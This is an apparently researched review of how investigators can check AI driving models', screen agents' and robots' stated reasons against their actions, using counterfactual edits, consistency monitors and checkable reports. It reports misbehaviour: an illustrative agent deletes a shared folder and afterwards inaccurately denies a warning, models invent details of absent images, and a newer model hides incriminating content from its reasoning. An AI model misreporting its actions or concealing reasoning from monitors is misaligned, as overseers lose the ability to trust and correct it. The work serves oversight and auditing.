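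The descriptions often get the general theme right and the details wrong. For a passage about a dynasty, for example, a description might name a king the passage never mentions. So for a screen agent, a description mentioning "other users" would be more credible than one mentioning "four people". These autoencoders were trained on activations from text, so an investigator would need to test them on screenshots before relying on them.

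### What the log has to contain

To recompute activations after an incident, investigators need the same records as for an exact re-run. For Alpamayo-1.5, those include the camera images and the car's motion history. Investigators also need any text the model had already generated, because later activations depend on it.

The exact weights also matter because engineers fit each readout to a particular model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested existing readouts on models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. The descriptions revealed the word at 14 to 27 percent of positions, so a readout can still be useful after fine-tuning. But *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found noticeably worse reconstruction for the largest model it tested.

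Fitting a probe requires labelled examples with and without the hazard, preferably from the same cameras, so a recording of the incident alone is not enough. A recorder that saves data only after crashes supplies almost no examples without the hazard, so companies should also keep a sample of ordinary operation. They should also avoid ending recordings too soon. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, operators stopped the real robot about two seconds after an attempt went wrong, so only 9 to 14 percent of the frames in failed attempts showed the failure.

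Companies could also run a few probes while the agent runs and log their scores. Twenty scores of four bytes each, updated ten times a second, would take up only 800 bytes a second. The log would have to identify the version of each probe. The scores would cover only hazards that engineers had anticipated.

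## What driving models say they saw

Many driving VLAs write a short reason in plain English before they plan a path, which is much easier to read than activations. An investigator who finds "stop for the pedestrian" in a crash log still has to test whether the car detected the pedestrian and tried to stop, as with any account an agent gives of itself.

### From a reason to a path

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2026) reviews 130 methods that put some form of reasoning between a driving model's observations and its actions, and finds that text is still the most common form. The driving model Alpamayo-1.5 writes a single sentence that gives a decision and its cause. ORION describes the scene, lists the important objects with their positions, and then recommends an action. AutoVLA writes a longer chain of reasoning.

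How the text can affect the path depends on the model's design. AutoVLA outputs its path as action tokens straight after the text, so those tokens can attend to the words. Alpamayo-1.5 has a separate path generator that attends to stored activations from both the images and the text. ORION's path generator receives a compressed summary of both. In all three, information from the images can reach the path without passing through the text, so training could leave the text with almost no influence. Tang and colleagues warn that such text may look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action.

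*ORION* (2025), which introduced the model of that name, shows example drives in which the path matches the written decision, and presents them as evidence of "surprising interpretability". Such examples are weaker evidence than they seem that the path depends on the written reason, or that the reason reflects the scene. Researchers can test the first claim by changing the text while keeping the images the same, and the second by changing the images.

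### Editing the reason

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran both tests. They studied AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-1.5 and its predecessor, Alpamayo-R1. For the first test, they gave each model an edited version of its own reason and left the images, motion history and random seed unchanged. They made five kinds of edit:

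- **Delete:** remove the text.
- **Filler:** replace it with the same number of meaningless tokens.
- **Swap:** insert a decision from another scene.
- **Rewrite:** have a language model change the decision, for example from nudging left to nudging right.
- **Negate:** use a fixed template to cancel the decision, so that a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian becomes one about a clear road.

Any change of wording can shift a path slightly, even if the meaning stays the same. Manalu and colleagues therefore also had a language model paraphrase each reason, and subtracted the paraphrase's effect:

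Δ(s) = D(a_edited, a_own) − D(a_paraphrased, a_own)

Here a_own is the path the model plans in scene s from its own reason, and D is the average distance between matching points on two paths. To compare models, they also measured how far blanking the cameras moved each path. The table gives Δ as a percentage of that camera effect. The ORION figures come from a different dataset from the others.

| Edit | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
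|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 26 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Filler | 17 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Swap | 4 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Rewrite | 10 | −1 | 15 | 19 |
| Negate | 1 | 4 | 3 | 18 |

AutoVLA and ORION needed some text in the usual place, but its content mattered much less. Reversing the decision in ORION's text moved its path slightly less than paraphrasing the text did. Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, barely responded to missing text but responded clearly to text with a different meaning.

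Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reason and path as weak, because changing the reason's meaning had at most 19 percent of the effect of blanking every camera. That seems a little harsh as a judgment of Alpamayo-1.5. Blanking every camera is an extreme change, and the rewritten decision still moved the end of the path by 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, over half the width of a typical lane. The edited text also contradicted the images, and a good driving model should give the images some weight when that happens.

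The measure also doesn't show the direction of the change. A large Δ means that the path changed, but the car might have sped up when the new text told it to slow down.

### Erasing the object that the reason names

For the second test, Manalu and colleagues erased the object that the model had given as its reason, using ObjectClear, an image editor that also removes shadows and reflections. Five people rated samples of its edits at 4.61 out of 5 on average. The researchers also discarded scenes in which a trace of the object remained, such as the red glow from an erased car's tail lights. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Each model then wrote a new reason and planned a new path.

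None of the new reasons described the erased object as still present, but the path did not always match the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had written that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path barely changed. Manalu and colleagues found such cases by inspection and do not report how often they occur.

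The truck example casts doubt on the first reason as well as the second. If the path barely changes when the truck disappears, the truck probably had little influence on it. The car's motion history could also explain the path, because the researchers left that history unchanged. A car already drifting right might have kept drifting with or without a truck.

### Left, right and the bend in the road

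Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited paths went in the direction given in the text. For every scene in which the reason included a move to the left or right, they compared that direction with the side on which the path ended.

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Gap between median endpoints, left and right |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
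| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | Not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

Alpamayo-1.5's 46 percent is no better than a coin toss, but the endpoint is a poor way to judge a small nudge. On a bend, a car can move left within its lane and still end up well to the right of where it was first pointing, and the paper describes no adjustment for the shape of the lane.

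This error can be estimated from the bend's radius. After travelling a distance *s* around a gentle bend of radius *R*, a car is about *s*²/(2*R*) to one side of its original heading. At 10 metres a second, it covers 64 metres in the 6.4 seconds that Alpamayo-1.5 plans ahead. A bend with a radius of 2 kilometres, which most drivers would hardly notice, moves the endpoint by about 1 metre, enough to hide a typical nudge. A radius of 300 metres moves it by almost 7 metres.

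*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives a real example from the same model. Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge left because of a trash bin, and the car did move 1.5 metres left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. An endpoint test would have counted this as a contradiction, because the road bent right and the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading.

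Bends in the road may not explain the whole result, because left and right bends should partly cancel out across many scenes. If the car usually nudged as stated, the median endpoints should then be more than 0.01 metres apart. But if the car moves around a trash bin and returns to the middle of the lane within 6.4 seconds, its endpoint won't show the nudge. We therefore can't tell from the 71 of 155 how often Alpamayo-1.5 contradicts itself. A fairer test would measure the largest change in the car's distance from the lane centre during the manoeuvre.

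AutoVLA's high score should also be interpreted cautiously. A gap of 7 metres suggests that many of its scenes involved turns or lane changes, which can be measured well from a path's endpoint. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, and its text and path could both follow that instruction without either affecting the other. That would fit the editing test, in which changing AutoVLA's stated decision had a fairly small effect.

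### Does Alpamayo-1.5's reason affect its driving?

Two other papers seem to reach opposite conclusions about the same model. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) injected contradictory reasons into four models in one real scene, where a car was accelerating straight through a green light. The five reasons were a pedestrian approaching the crosswalk, a light that had turned red, and separate instructions to accelerate, turn left, and turn right. Alpamayo-1.5's paths stayed close together whichever reason it received, even when the researchers hid the images, the motion history, or both. A second driving model, OpenREAD, responded to the reasons only when they hid the images.

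Chembu and colleagues conclude that the text did not help determine the path in this scene. They also report almost no correlation between models' scores on cause-and-effect questions and the accuracy of their planned paths. But they compared 13 different models, so this result can't establish whether any one model uses its own reasoning.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found that Alpamayo-1.5's text did affect its driving. They ran it on empty roads in the CARLA simulator and replaced the model's stated reason with a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian or a stationary car. On the urban road, the pedestrian sentence shortened the path planned for the next two seconds by 0.35 metres and the car sentence shortened it by 0.39 metres, while a sentence about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When they inserted the car sentence at every step and let the simulated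 car follow the model's plans, it had travelled 20.1 metres less after 5.9 seconds, about a third of the route.

| | Chembu and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Manalu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | One real scene | Two simulated empty roads | 349 real driving events |
| Text | Five contradictory reasons | Reasons to stop or accelerate | Edits of the model's own reason |
| Measure | Appearance of plotted paths | Change in forward distance | Distance between paths, minus the paraphrase effect |
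| Effect on Alpamayo-1.5 | None visible | 0.33 to 0.39 m shorter when told to stop | Average shift of 0.48 to 0.64 m when the meaning changed |

The two teams measured the effect differently, which probably explains part of the disagreement. At 8.5 metres a second, the top speed in the CARLA tests, a car covers 17 metres in two seconds. A change of 0.35 metres is about 2 percent of that distance and would be hard to see on a plot. The change matters when it repeats, because the car starts each new plan at a slightly lower speed.

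Alpamayo-1.5 was trained on real footage, so simulated images may influence it less than real ones would. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper limits. They also found that the text had more influence when the images were less clear. When the simulation contained an obstacle but the stated reason was that the road was clear, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four of four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped every time for a stationary car that filled the lane.

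Neither point explains why Alpamayo-1.5 ignored the text when Chembu and colleagues hid the images. With no green light to contradict it, an instruction to turn left should have had more influence, and a turn is easy to see on a plot. The injected text may never have properly reached the path generator. Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt the stored activations from the new text and confirmed that doing the same with the model's own reason left its planned path unchanged. Chembu and colleagues describe no comparable check for Alpamayo-1.5.

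Manalu and colleagues used real footage in the model's usual format and still found an effect, so Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason probably does influence its path, but modestly when the images are clear. That would also fit the earlier test with a vehicle turned sideways, where the text changed far more than the planned distance did.

### ORION's text and the word "depicts"

Nguyen and colleagues found no such link between meaning and motion in ORION, although its text appeared to match its driving better than Alpamayo-1.5's did. They sorted both the stated decision and the commanded speed into accelerating, maintaining speed or slowing down, allowing more than one category where the meaning was unclear. ORION's text and action agreed 74 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the scenario and the distance to the hazard. Alpamayo-1.5's agreement fell as low as 13 percent when it approached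 a stopped car, partly because it braked early and was already crawling while its stated decision was still to slow down.

The agreement between ORION's text and its driving turned out to be misleading when the researchers changed the text. Given a reason to stop for a pedestrian, ORION drove faster, averaging 8.17 metres a second instead of 6.45. The researchers then took a reason ORION had written when it braked and injected it throughout another run. This shortened the planned path by an average of 0.44 metres over three seconds, even though the text recommended maintaining speed. Shuffling the words shortened the path by 0.43 metres, and replacing them with the word "depicts", repeated to the same length, shortened it by 0.85 metres.

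ORION learned from CARLA footage, so unfamiliar images are unlikely to explain this. ORION's path responded to some property of the text, such as length or particular words, rather than to the meaning. The text and the driving usually matched because both depended on the same images.

When a model's text does affect its driving, errors in the text can disrupt the driving. On a quiet suburban road, Alpamayo-1.5 got stuck in all four trials while its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that were not there. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the text with a reason to accelerate, it finished the route every time. In audit terms, the text about the obstacles had authority over the car even though the obstacles had no exposure.

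### Comparing the reason with the plan

If a car's stated reason should match its path, software can compare the two as the car drives and raise an alarm when they don't match. Yu and colleagues built such monitors for Alpamayo-1.5, using 150 pairs of reasons and paths from reconstructions of real drives.

Before comparing the reasons with anything, the researchers checked by hand whether each one fit the images, described a safe manoeuvre and made sense. A third of the reasons failed, and 43 of those 50 included a claim that the images didn't support. In one, the model wrote that it was keeping its distance from a vehicle directly ahead, but the vehicle was in the next lane. These results are less encouraging than those of the object-removal test, in which the text always stopped mentioning the erased object. Reasons for following another car were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but reasons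 involving lane changes were reliable in only 16 of 42.

In the 100 cases with reliable reasons, annotators judged 26 paths inconsistent with the text. This rate is probably a better guide to Alpamayo-1.5's behaviour than the endpoint test, because the annotators could consider the road. But Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so the rate may differ in ordinary driving.

The best monitor gives a language model the reason, the path, and the path's distance from the centre of the lane. To work out which lane the car is following, the software chooses the possible route on a detailed map with the smallest Σₖ eₖ², where eₖ is the car's sideways distance from the route at point k. It then gives the language model the change eₖ − e₀, which distinguishes a sideways nudge from a bend in the road.

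With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, adding the lane information raised the number of inconsistent paths the monitor caught from 18 to 21, out of 26, and cut false alarms from 15 to 4. The monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of inconsistencies caught with the share of alarms that were correct, rose from 0.61 to 0.82.

Inconsistency was also a useful but incomplete sign of danger. Nine of the 100 paths were unsafe. Seven of those did not match their stated reasons, and the lane-aware monitor flagged all seven, along with 18 safe paths. The other two matched their reasons, as did 5 of 15 unsafe paths in a separate set of hazardous scenes. This kind of monitor isn't designed to catch a car that correctly carries out a dangerous plan.

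Speed is another problem. Alpamayo-1.5 makes a new plan ten times a second, while one of the hosted language models took a median of 3.75 seconds to check a plan. A faster model took 0.10 seconds, but its F1 score was only 0.65. An investigator working after a crash can wait, so the slower models may be more useful for audits than for driving. Someone would still have to check the stated reasons against the images first, because the monitor's results depend on those reasons being reliable.

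*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes a monitor that could help with that first check. It uses the observations and the text written so far to predict whether a model's reasoning will turn out to be correct. It does this before the model generates an action, so the system can also try to correct the reasoning. Combined with a check on the path, the monitor could cover both claims that a written reason implies.

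### Training on the planner's own reasons

In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent the mismatch during training. Developers often train driving models on reasons that people or other models write after seeing what a car did. These reasons may sound plausible but may not be why the car did it. Gao and colleagues instead use conventional planners with explicit rules and record the calculations that lead to each path.

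For an observation x, a planner p produces a path y and a record z of its calculations, and software then turns the record into a written reason r:

(y, z) = p(x), r = A(z)

The written reason covers the scene, the rule or constraint that applies, the options the planner considered, and its decision. For example, it might describe a slow car ahead, the minimum safe gap, the possible manoeuvres, and the choice to slow down. The researchers used three planners in simulation and matched each type of scene to the planner that handled it best. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write the reason and plan the path.

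| Training data | Average error over 3 s, three cameras | Miss rate | Average error over 3 s, eight cameras | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 0.47 | 8.30% | 0.54 | 10.13% |
| Paths and short reasons | 0.28 | 6.90% | 0.27 | 6.50% |
| Paths and detailed reasons | 0.26 | 6.40% | 0.26 | 5.99% |

The miss rate is the share of paths whose error exceeded a set limit. The reasons clearly helped the model copy the planners' paths, and even short ones provided most of the benefit. But all the tests were open-loop and used simulated drives.

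Gao and colleagues argue that this method ties the reason to the motion "by construction". That is true of the planner, whose calculations produced the path, but not necessarily of the trained network, which learns to output both and could still plan mostly from the images. The better paths are consistent with a model that uses its reasons, but they could also come from the extra information in the training data. No experiment edits the trained model's reason to check whether the path changes. Manalu and colleagues' method would be a good way to test this.

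Developers can also train a model further by rewarding it when its reason and path agree. NVIDIA did this with Alpamayo-1.5, which may be why its path responds to meaning more consistently than Alpamayo-R1's does. However, Chembu and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5 answered only 36.9 percent of their questions about cause and effect correctly, compared with 70.6 percent for a general-purpose model from the family it was built on. Answers in the wrong format counted as errors. They suspect that rewarding agreement taught the model to write reasons suited to familiar movements, at the expense of reasoning about unusual ones, but this hypothesis is based only on comparing how three models were trained.

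### When a matching reason names the wrong cause

Suppose a car approaches a red light at a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting on the kerb. The model writes "stop for the pedestrian", and the car stops. The pedestrian is there and the path matches the text, so a monitor would raise no alarm. But the red light may have been the only thing that affected the path. If so, the car might not stop when the light is green and a pedestrian steps into the road.

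Agreement between the reason and the path can't rule this out, because one cause can produce both. Yu and colleagues cite a study by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who disturbed the sensor input to Alpamayo-R1 and found that its paths shifted 5.3 times as much when its reasons also changed. The changed reasons may have moved the paths, or the worst disturbances might simply have affected both.

A stated reason can also name the right cause even if the text has no influence on the path, because the pedestrian might affect the text and the path separately. If an investigator changes the text and the path stays the same, the car didn't act on the text, but the stated reason may still be true.

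To test whether the pedestrian mattered, the investigator should erase the pedestrian, change the light to green, and then do both, since the pedestrian or the red light alone might be enough to stop the car. Manalu and colleagues let the models write a new reason after each erasure, so the path could have changed because of the new image or the new reason. The investigator can separate these effects by erasing the pedestrian while keeping the original reason, then restoring the pedestrian and changing only the reason. If only the first change affects the path, the car was responding to the image, and correcting the reason would not make it safer. If only the second does, the pedestrian could affect the path only through the written reason, and a mistake in that one sentence alone could cause a crash.

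## What screen agents and robots say they saw

A driving model usually writes its reason just before it plans a path. Computer-use agents and robots also produce accounts at other times, so an investigator should note when the agent wrote each one and what was in its prompt.

Before clicking, the agent that deleted a shared folder might write, "A dialog asks me to confirm, so I'll click Delete." When it finishes, it sends the office manager the summary "I removed three old project folders." The next day an investigator asks whether the dialog contained a warning, and the agent answers that it did not. A robot often writes an object list and a subtask before each motion, such as "The cup is left of the plate. Grasp the cup."

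### Before the action and after it

Text written before the click is better evidence of what the agent saw than text written afterwards, because only the earlier text could have affected the click. When the agent later writes a summary, its prompt may contain the outcome, and it can produce an account that fits that outcome.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives some support for reading the earlier text. Monitoring models inferred safety-relevant facts about GPT-5.4's behaviour substantially better when they could read its written reasoning than when they saw only its actions and final answers. That advantage may be shrinking, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

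As with driving models, text that matches an action may not have caused it, even if the agent wrote the text first. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) count reasoning as faithful only if the observation affects the action only through the text. Text can fail this strict standard even when it is consistent with both the scene and the action. For example, the agent might correctly write that nobody has edited the folder since 2019, then click "Delete" mainly because it had just deleted two other folders.

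An investigator may also want to ask what the agent would have done with input it lacked. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested how well models answer this kind of question. They withheld part of the input from ten vision-language models, asked each whether restoring it would change its answer, and then restored it. The models changed their answers more often than they had predicted in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and condition. The median rate of change reached 70.1 percent on one task, while the median predicted rate never exceeded 9.6 percent. The investigator would learn more by giving the model the missing input than by asking how it would respond to it.

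### Descriptions of images that were never there

An agent asked later about a screenshot that is no longer in its prompt can also describe it in detail. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked models about images without supplying any, in 20 categories ranging from medical scans to everyday pictures. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described details of the absent images more than 60 percent of the time on average. With the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add to prompts, most models did so 90 to 100 percent of the time. The invented details included licence plates and expiry dates.

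These are late-2025 models, and newer ones may do better. *Honesty & Hallucinations* describes a related Anthropic test with 500 prompts that refer to a missing attachment or contain an unfilled placeholder. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing content 93.8 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 91.8 percent of the time. The prompts differed from those in *Mirage*, and the missing attachments weren't necessarily images, so these figures don't show how much the problem has shrunk. In a second set of 500 prompts, which called for tools the model didn't have, Mythos Preview avoided inventing a capability 84.8 percent of the time. An auditor therefore needs to find a matching tool call in the log before accepting an agent's claim that it checked a folder.

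A slightly different fault occurs when the capture fails and the harness sends a blank image. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, gave blank images to nine open-weight models and sorted 9,000 model-question pairs by outcome. In 47.8 percent, the model declined to answer. In 28.1 percent, by the researchers' measures, the blank image registered in the model and affected its output probabilities, but the model still made up an answer. In 80 percent of those made-up answers, human reviewers found no sign that the image had been blank, so an auditor relying on them would miss a fault that had registered in the model.

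Models in the Qwen3-VL family refused in 93 to 98 percent of cases, while Pixtral-12B answered in 72 percent. An investigator therefore can't apply one model's rate to another.

A model can also answer correctly without using the image. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six standard benchmarks, and the four models they compared kept an average of 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy. A "Delete" dialog is at least as predictable as many benchmark questions, so a model could describe its two buttons without a screenshot.

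The investigator can check for this by asking the same question many times with and without the screenshot. If the agent reports "no warning" in 90 of 100 runs with the image and 88 of 100 without, its answer is almost no evidence about the dialog. The wording of the question also matters. Asadi and colleagues found that a model's accuracy fell when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess, so the same model behaves differently when the question presupposes an image. It is better to ask the agent first whether the prompt contains a screenshot, and better still to check the log.

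### When the thought and the click disagree

Many phone agents write a short thought before each action. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the thought and the action disagree, using recorded tasks in which the correct next action was already known. A second model read each thought, along with the screenshot and any history, and inferred the action the thought implied. The researchers then compared both the implied action and the agent's actual action with the correct one.

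An agent's action can fail to match its stated thought in two ways. In one, the thought is right but the action is wrong, as when an agent writes that it will press "Cancel" and clicks beside it. In the other, the action is right but the thought implied a different one. The table gives each as a percentage of all steps, for four of the six models on three sets of Android tasks.

| Model | Right thought, wrong action: AITZ | CAGUI | AndroidControl | Wrong thought, right action: AITZ | CAGUI | AndroidControl |
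|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 3.5 | 2.3 | 8.7 | 9.4 | 8.1 | 3.4 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 11.9 | 15.3 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 10.3 | 21.8 | 12.3 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 12.2 | 18.3 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 6.2 |

A right thought with a wrong action was the more common mismatch in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and task set. This mismatch is the bigger problem for auditors, because anyone who reads only the thoughts would conclude that the agent had done the right thing. AgentCPM-GUI more often paired a wrong thought with a right action on CAGUI, a set of Chinese apps. It had been trained on Chinese apps, and Dong and colleagues suspect that it had learned shortcuts from screen to action that bypass the thought.

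The exact percentages are less certain than they look. Judged against human annotations, the second model was wrong in 6 to 23 percent of cases, depending on the agent and the task set, and that error rate is about as large as the mismatch rates it was measuring. The second model was also one of the agents under test, AgentCPM-GUI-8B. Because it could see the screenshot, it may sometimes have worked out the correct action from the screen and attributed it to a vague thought.

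Some mismatches are also trivial. In one example of a wrong thought with a right action, an agent looking for podcasts in the *New York Times* app wrote that it would click the back button in the top left corner, then used the phone's back key instead. The scoring rule counts this as a contradiction, but most people would call it the same plan.

These are all open-weight models from 2025, and today's leading agents probably click more accurately. Larger models had smaller gaps in the study, but it is inconsistent about how much smaller. It reports execution gaps above 10 percent on AndroidControl for the 72-billion-parameter UI-TARS models, but gaps of about 9 percent for two 7-billion-parameter versions.

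### Robots that write before they move

Robotics researchers call the reasoning a robot writes before it moves "embodied chain-of-thought". In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found much the same gap between plan and action in robots that Dong and colleagues found in phone agents. On tasks similar to those in its training, their robot model wrote the correct plan every time, and most failures came from motions that didn't follow the plan. In one example, the model planned to pick up the soup, but the arm picked up the cream cheese.

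*When Reasoning Helps Action* measured this mismatch at the gripper for DeepThinkVLA, a robot model that writes new reasoning before each chunk of ten actions. When the reasoning mentioned grasping or releasing, the gripper's fingers moved at least 2 millimetres in the stated direction during the chunk in 9.0 percent of cases, and in the opposite direction in 14.9 percent. In the other 76.1 percent, they moved less than 2 millimetres.

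That last figure is weaker evidence of a mismatch between text and action than it seems, because an arm still moving towards a cup need not close its gripper within ten actions, even if "grasp the cup" accurately describes its plan. The contradictions are stronger evidence. After text about releasing an object, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

#### Editing the robot's text

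Two teams edited DeepThinkVLA's reasoning and got results that seem to conflict. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, the robot completed 86 of 100 simulated tasks with its own reasoning text, 89 with corrected text, 87 with the wrong object names, 90 with gibberish and 91 with no text. None of the differences was statistically significant, though the test could have missed an effect of up to about 10 points. The edits changed the robot's motions, but not in the direction the new text specified. Gripper commands differed in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the edited chunks.

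*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports a large effect from replacing every object name in a text with another, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". The study ran 600 simulated episodes for each combination of instruction and reasoning.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The robot's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
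| Object names swapped | The robot's own, written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

Supplying the correct reasoning raised the success rate from 11.5 to 59.3 percent, with gains on all ten tasks. The reasoning can therefore strongly affect what this robot does.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Trinh and colleagues used LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks start from the same scene and the robot can identify the task only from language. In earlier runs, swapping names in the reasoning lowered scores by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal, but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on three other sets of tasks, where the scene reveals more about the task.

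The instruction in *When Reasoning Helps Action* was always correct, so the robot could still get the object's name from it when its reasoning was gibberish. The two warnings had the same problem. Trinh and colleagues' last two rows avoid it because the instruction was corrupted and only the reasoning still named the right object.

An investigator should therefore edit the text in the situation where the accident happened. A result from another set of tasks could be very wrong, even with the same robot. Improving the text also does not guarantee better behaviour. *When Reasoning Helps Action* tested a method that steers what a model writes. The method raised the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's statements about what it was holding from 69.3 to 90.2 percent, but the model's task success went from 78.9 to 78.3 percent. The same method did cut the collision rate of the driving model Alpamayo-1.5 on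 difficult drives, from 15.3 to 10.7 percent.

### A second model checks the click

An agent can reason soundly and still make a bad click, so a checker should look at the click itself. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic model that checks a proposed click before the harness performs it. The software draws a marker on the screenshot at the proposed coordinates. The critic identifies what is under the marker, predicts what the click will do, and judges whether that helps with the task. If it rates the click "Bad", it explains the error and the agent tries again. During training, the researchers hid the agent's stated intention in 30 percent of the examples so that the critic couldn't rely on it.

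Across web, phone and desktop tasks, the critic raised Gemini-3-Flash's average success from 41.4 to 50.4 percent and Qwen3-VL-32B's from 31.0 to 38.3 percent. None of the five alternative methods improved Gemini-3-Flash's average, and one lowered it to 36.1 percent. Part of the gain came from a running summary of the task, which the critic also writes. An investigator would need to know how often the critic correctly identifies what is under the marker before relying on its account, and task success doesn't measure that.

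The same check works on a stored screenshot after an incident. The investigator should keep an unmarked copy, because a marker over a small button can cover its label.

#### When both models make the same mistake

A second opinion is worth less if the second model resembles the first. Two models with the same image encoder may both lose small grey type when they process a screenshot. Two models with similar training data may both take an unfamiliar icon for "archive" when it means "delete". If each model misses a warning with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

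P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

When each model's error rate *p* is 10 percent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 percent if their errors are independent, 5.5 percent if the correlation is 0.5, and 10 percent if they always fail together, in which case the checker catches none of the other model's errors.

Lee and colleagues trained their critic from Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen3-VL-32B wrote the training examples, helped filter them, and was one of the two agents the critic checked. The critic clearly helped that agent, so the two models can't make all the same errors, but the success rates don't show how many they share. An investigator can measure the overlap by giving both models screenshots with known contents and counting how often they miss the same thing. Using a checker from another developer is a sensible precaution, although it may have learned from similar web pages.

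### Looking up the click in the accessibility tree

Ordinary code can sometimes identify what an agent clicked without a second model. *ProBench* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for phone apps. The code searches the accessibility tree for the smallest clickable element that contains the click's coordinates, then reads its text and description. If both are empty, it uses the element's internal name, such as "filter_icon", and any text in the elements inside it. An investigator can compare the result with what the agent said it clicked, such as "Sort by price".

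Yang and colleagues also had a model write descriptions by comparing the screenshots before and after each click, with the click marked. They gave the descriptions from each method to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged whether the agent had completed the task and its required steps. People agreed with 89.7 percent of its judgments when the descriptions came from the tree and 94.1 percent when they came from the screenshots. These figures include the judge's mistakes, so they don't measure the lookup alone. A mismatch may also mean that the tree is wrong and the agent's claim is right.

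### A report that code can check

A report with fixed fields gives code more to compare with the log than a free-form sentence such as "I confirmed the deletion." TACTILE, a software layer built by Liu and colleagues, already attaches several useful fields to each possible target: an identifier, the source of the evidence, the role or text, the state, the position, and the available actions. After an action, it observes the screen again and records when the evidence of success is weak.

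For the "Delete" dialog, a report in this style might look like the one below. The entries are invented.

| Field | Entry | Check | Can code do it without a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Hash of the image | Compare with the image in the logged request | Yes |
| Target | Button, "Delete", enabled | Look up the element at the click | Yes, if the tree is accurate |
| Click | 812, 540 | Compare with the click performed and the button's edges | Yes |
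| Warnings on screen | None | Search the tree for text that the report omits | Partly |
| Expected result | "2019 archive" disappears from the drive | List the folders after the click | Yes |
| Reason | The folder is old | Change the date and rerun the step | No |

The harness should fill in the hash, since it has the image and the agent could get the hash wrong. The agent should fill in the other fields before it clicks, and the harness should store them where the agent can't edit them.

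In this case, the code would confirm the target, the click and the result. It would also find that the report omitted a line in the tree, "4 people are editing files in this folder". Code can list such lines, but a long page might produce dozens, and someone has to decide whether each one is a warning. The omission would show that the report was incomplete, but not whether the model failed to read the line or read it and left it out.

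A report can also pass these checks when the model never received the screenshot, because an agent with access to the tree can copy the button's label from there. To detect this, the harness could print a random four-digit number in a blank corner of each screenshot, leave it out of the tree, and require the agent to include it in the report. A correct number would show that the image arrived and the model read that corner, but not that it read the small grey type in the middle. Asking the agent to report the number and list warnings changes its task slightly, so tests of the agent should use the same report form.

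Robots have an advantage here because an auditor can check some of what they write against their own sensors. In one example from *When Reasoning Helps Action*, DeepThinkVLA wrote that it was holding a moka pot when its gripper was empty. The finger width would have exposed the error if the fingers were fully open or fully closed. If they had stopped partway, the robot might have been holding something, but checking whether it was the pot would require a camera image and another model.
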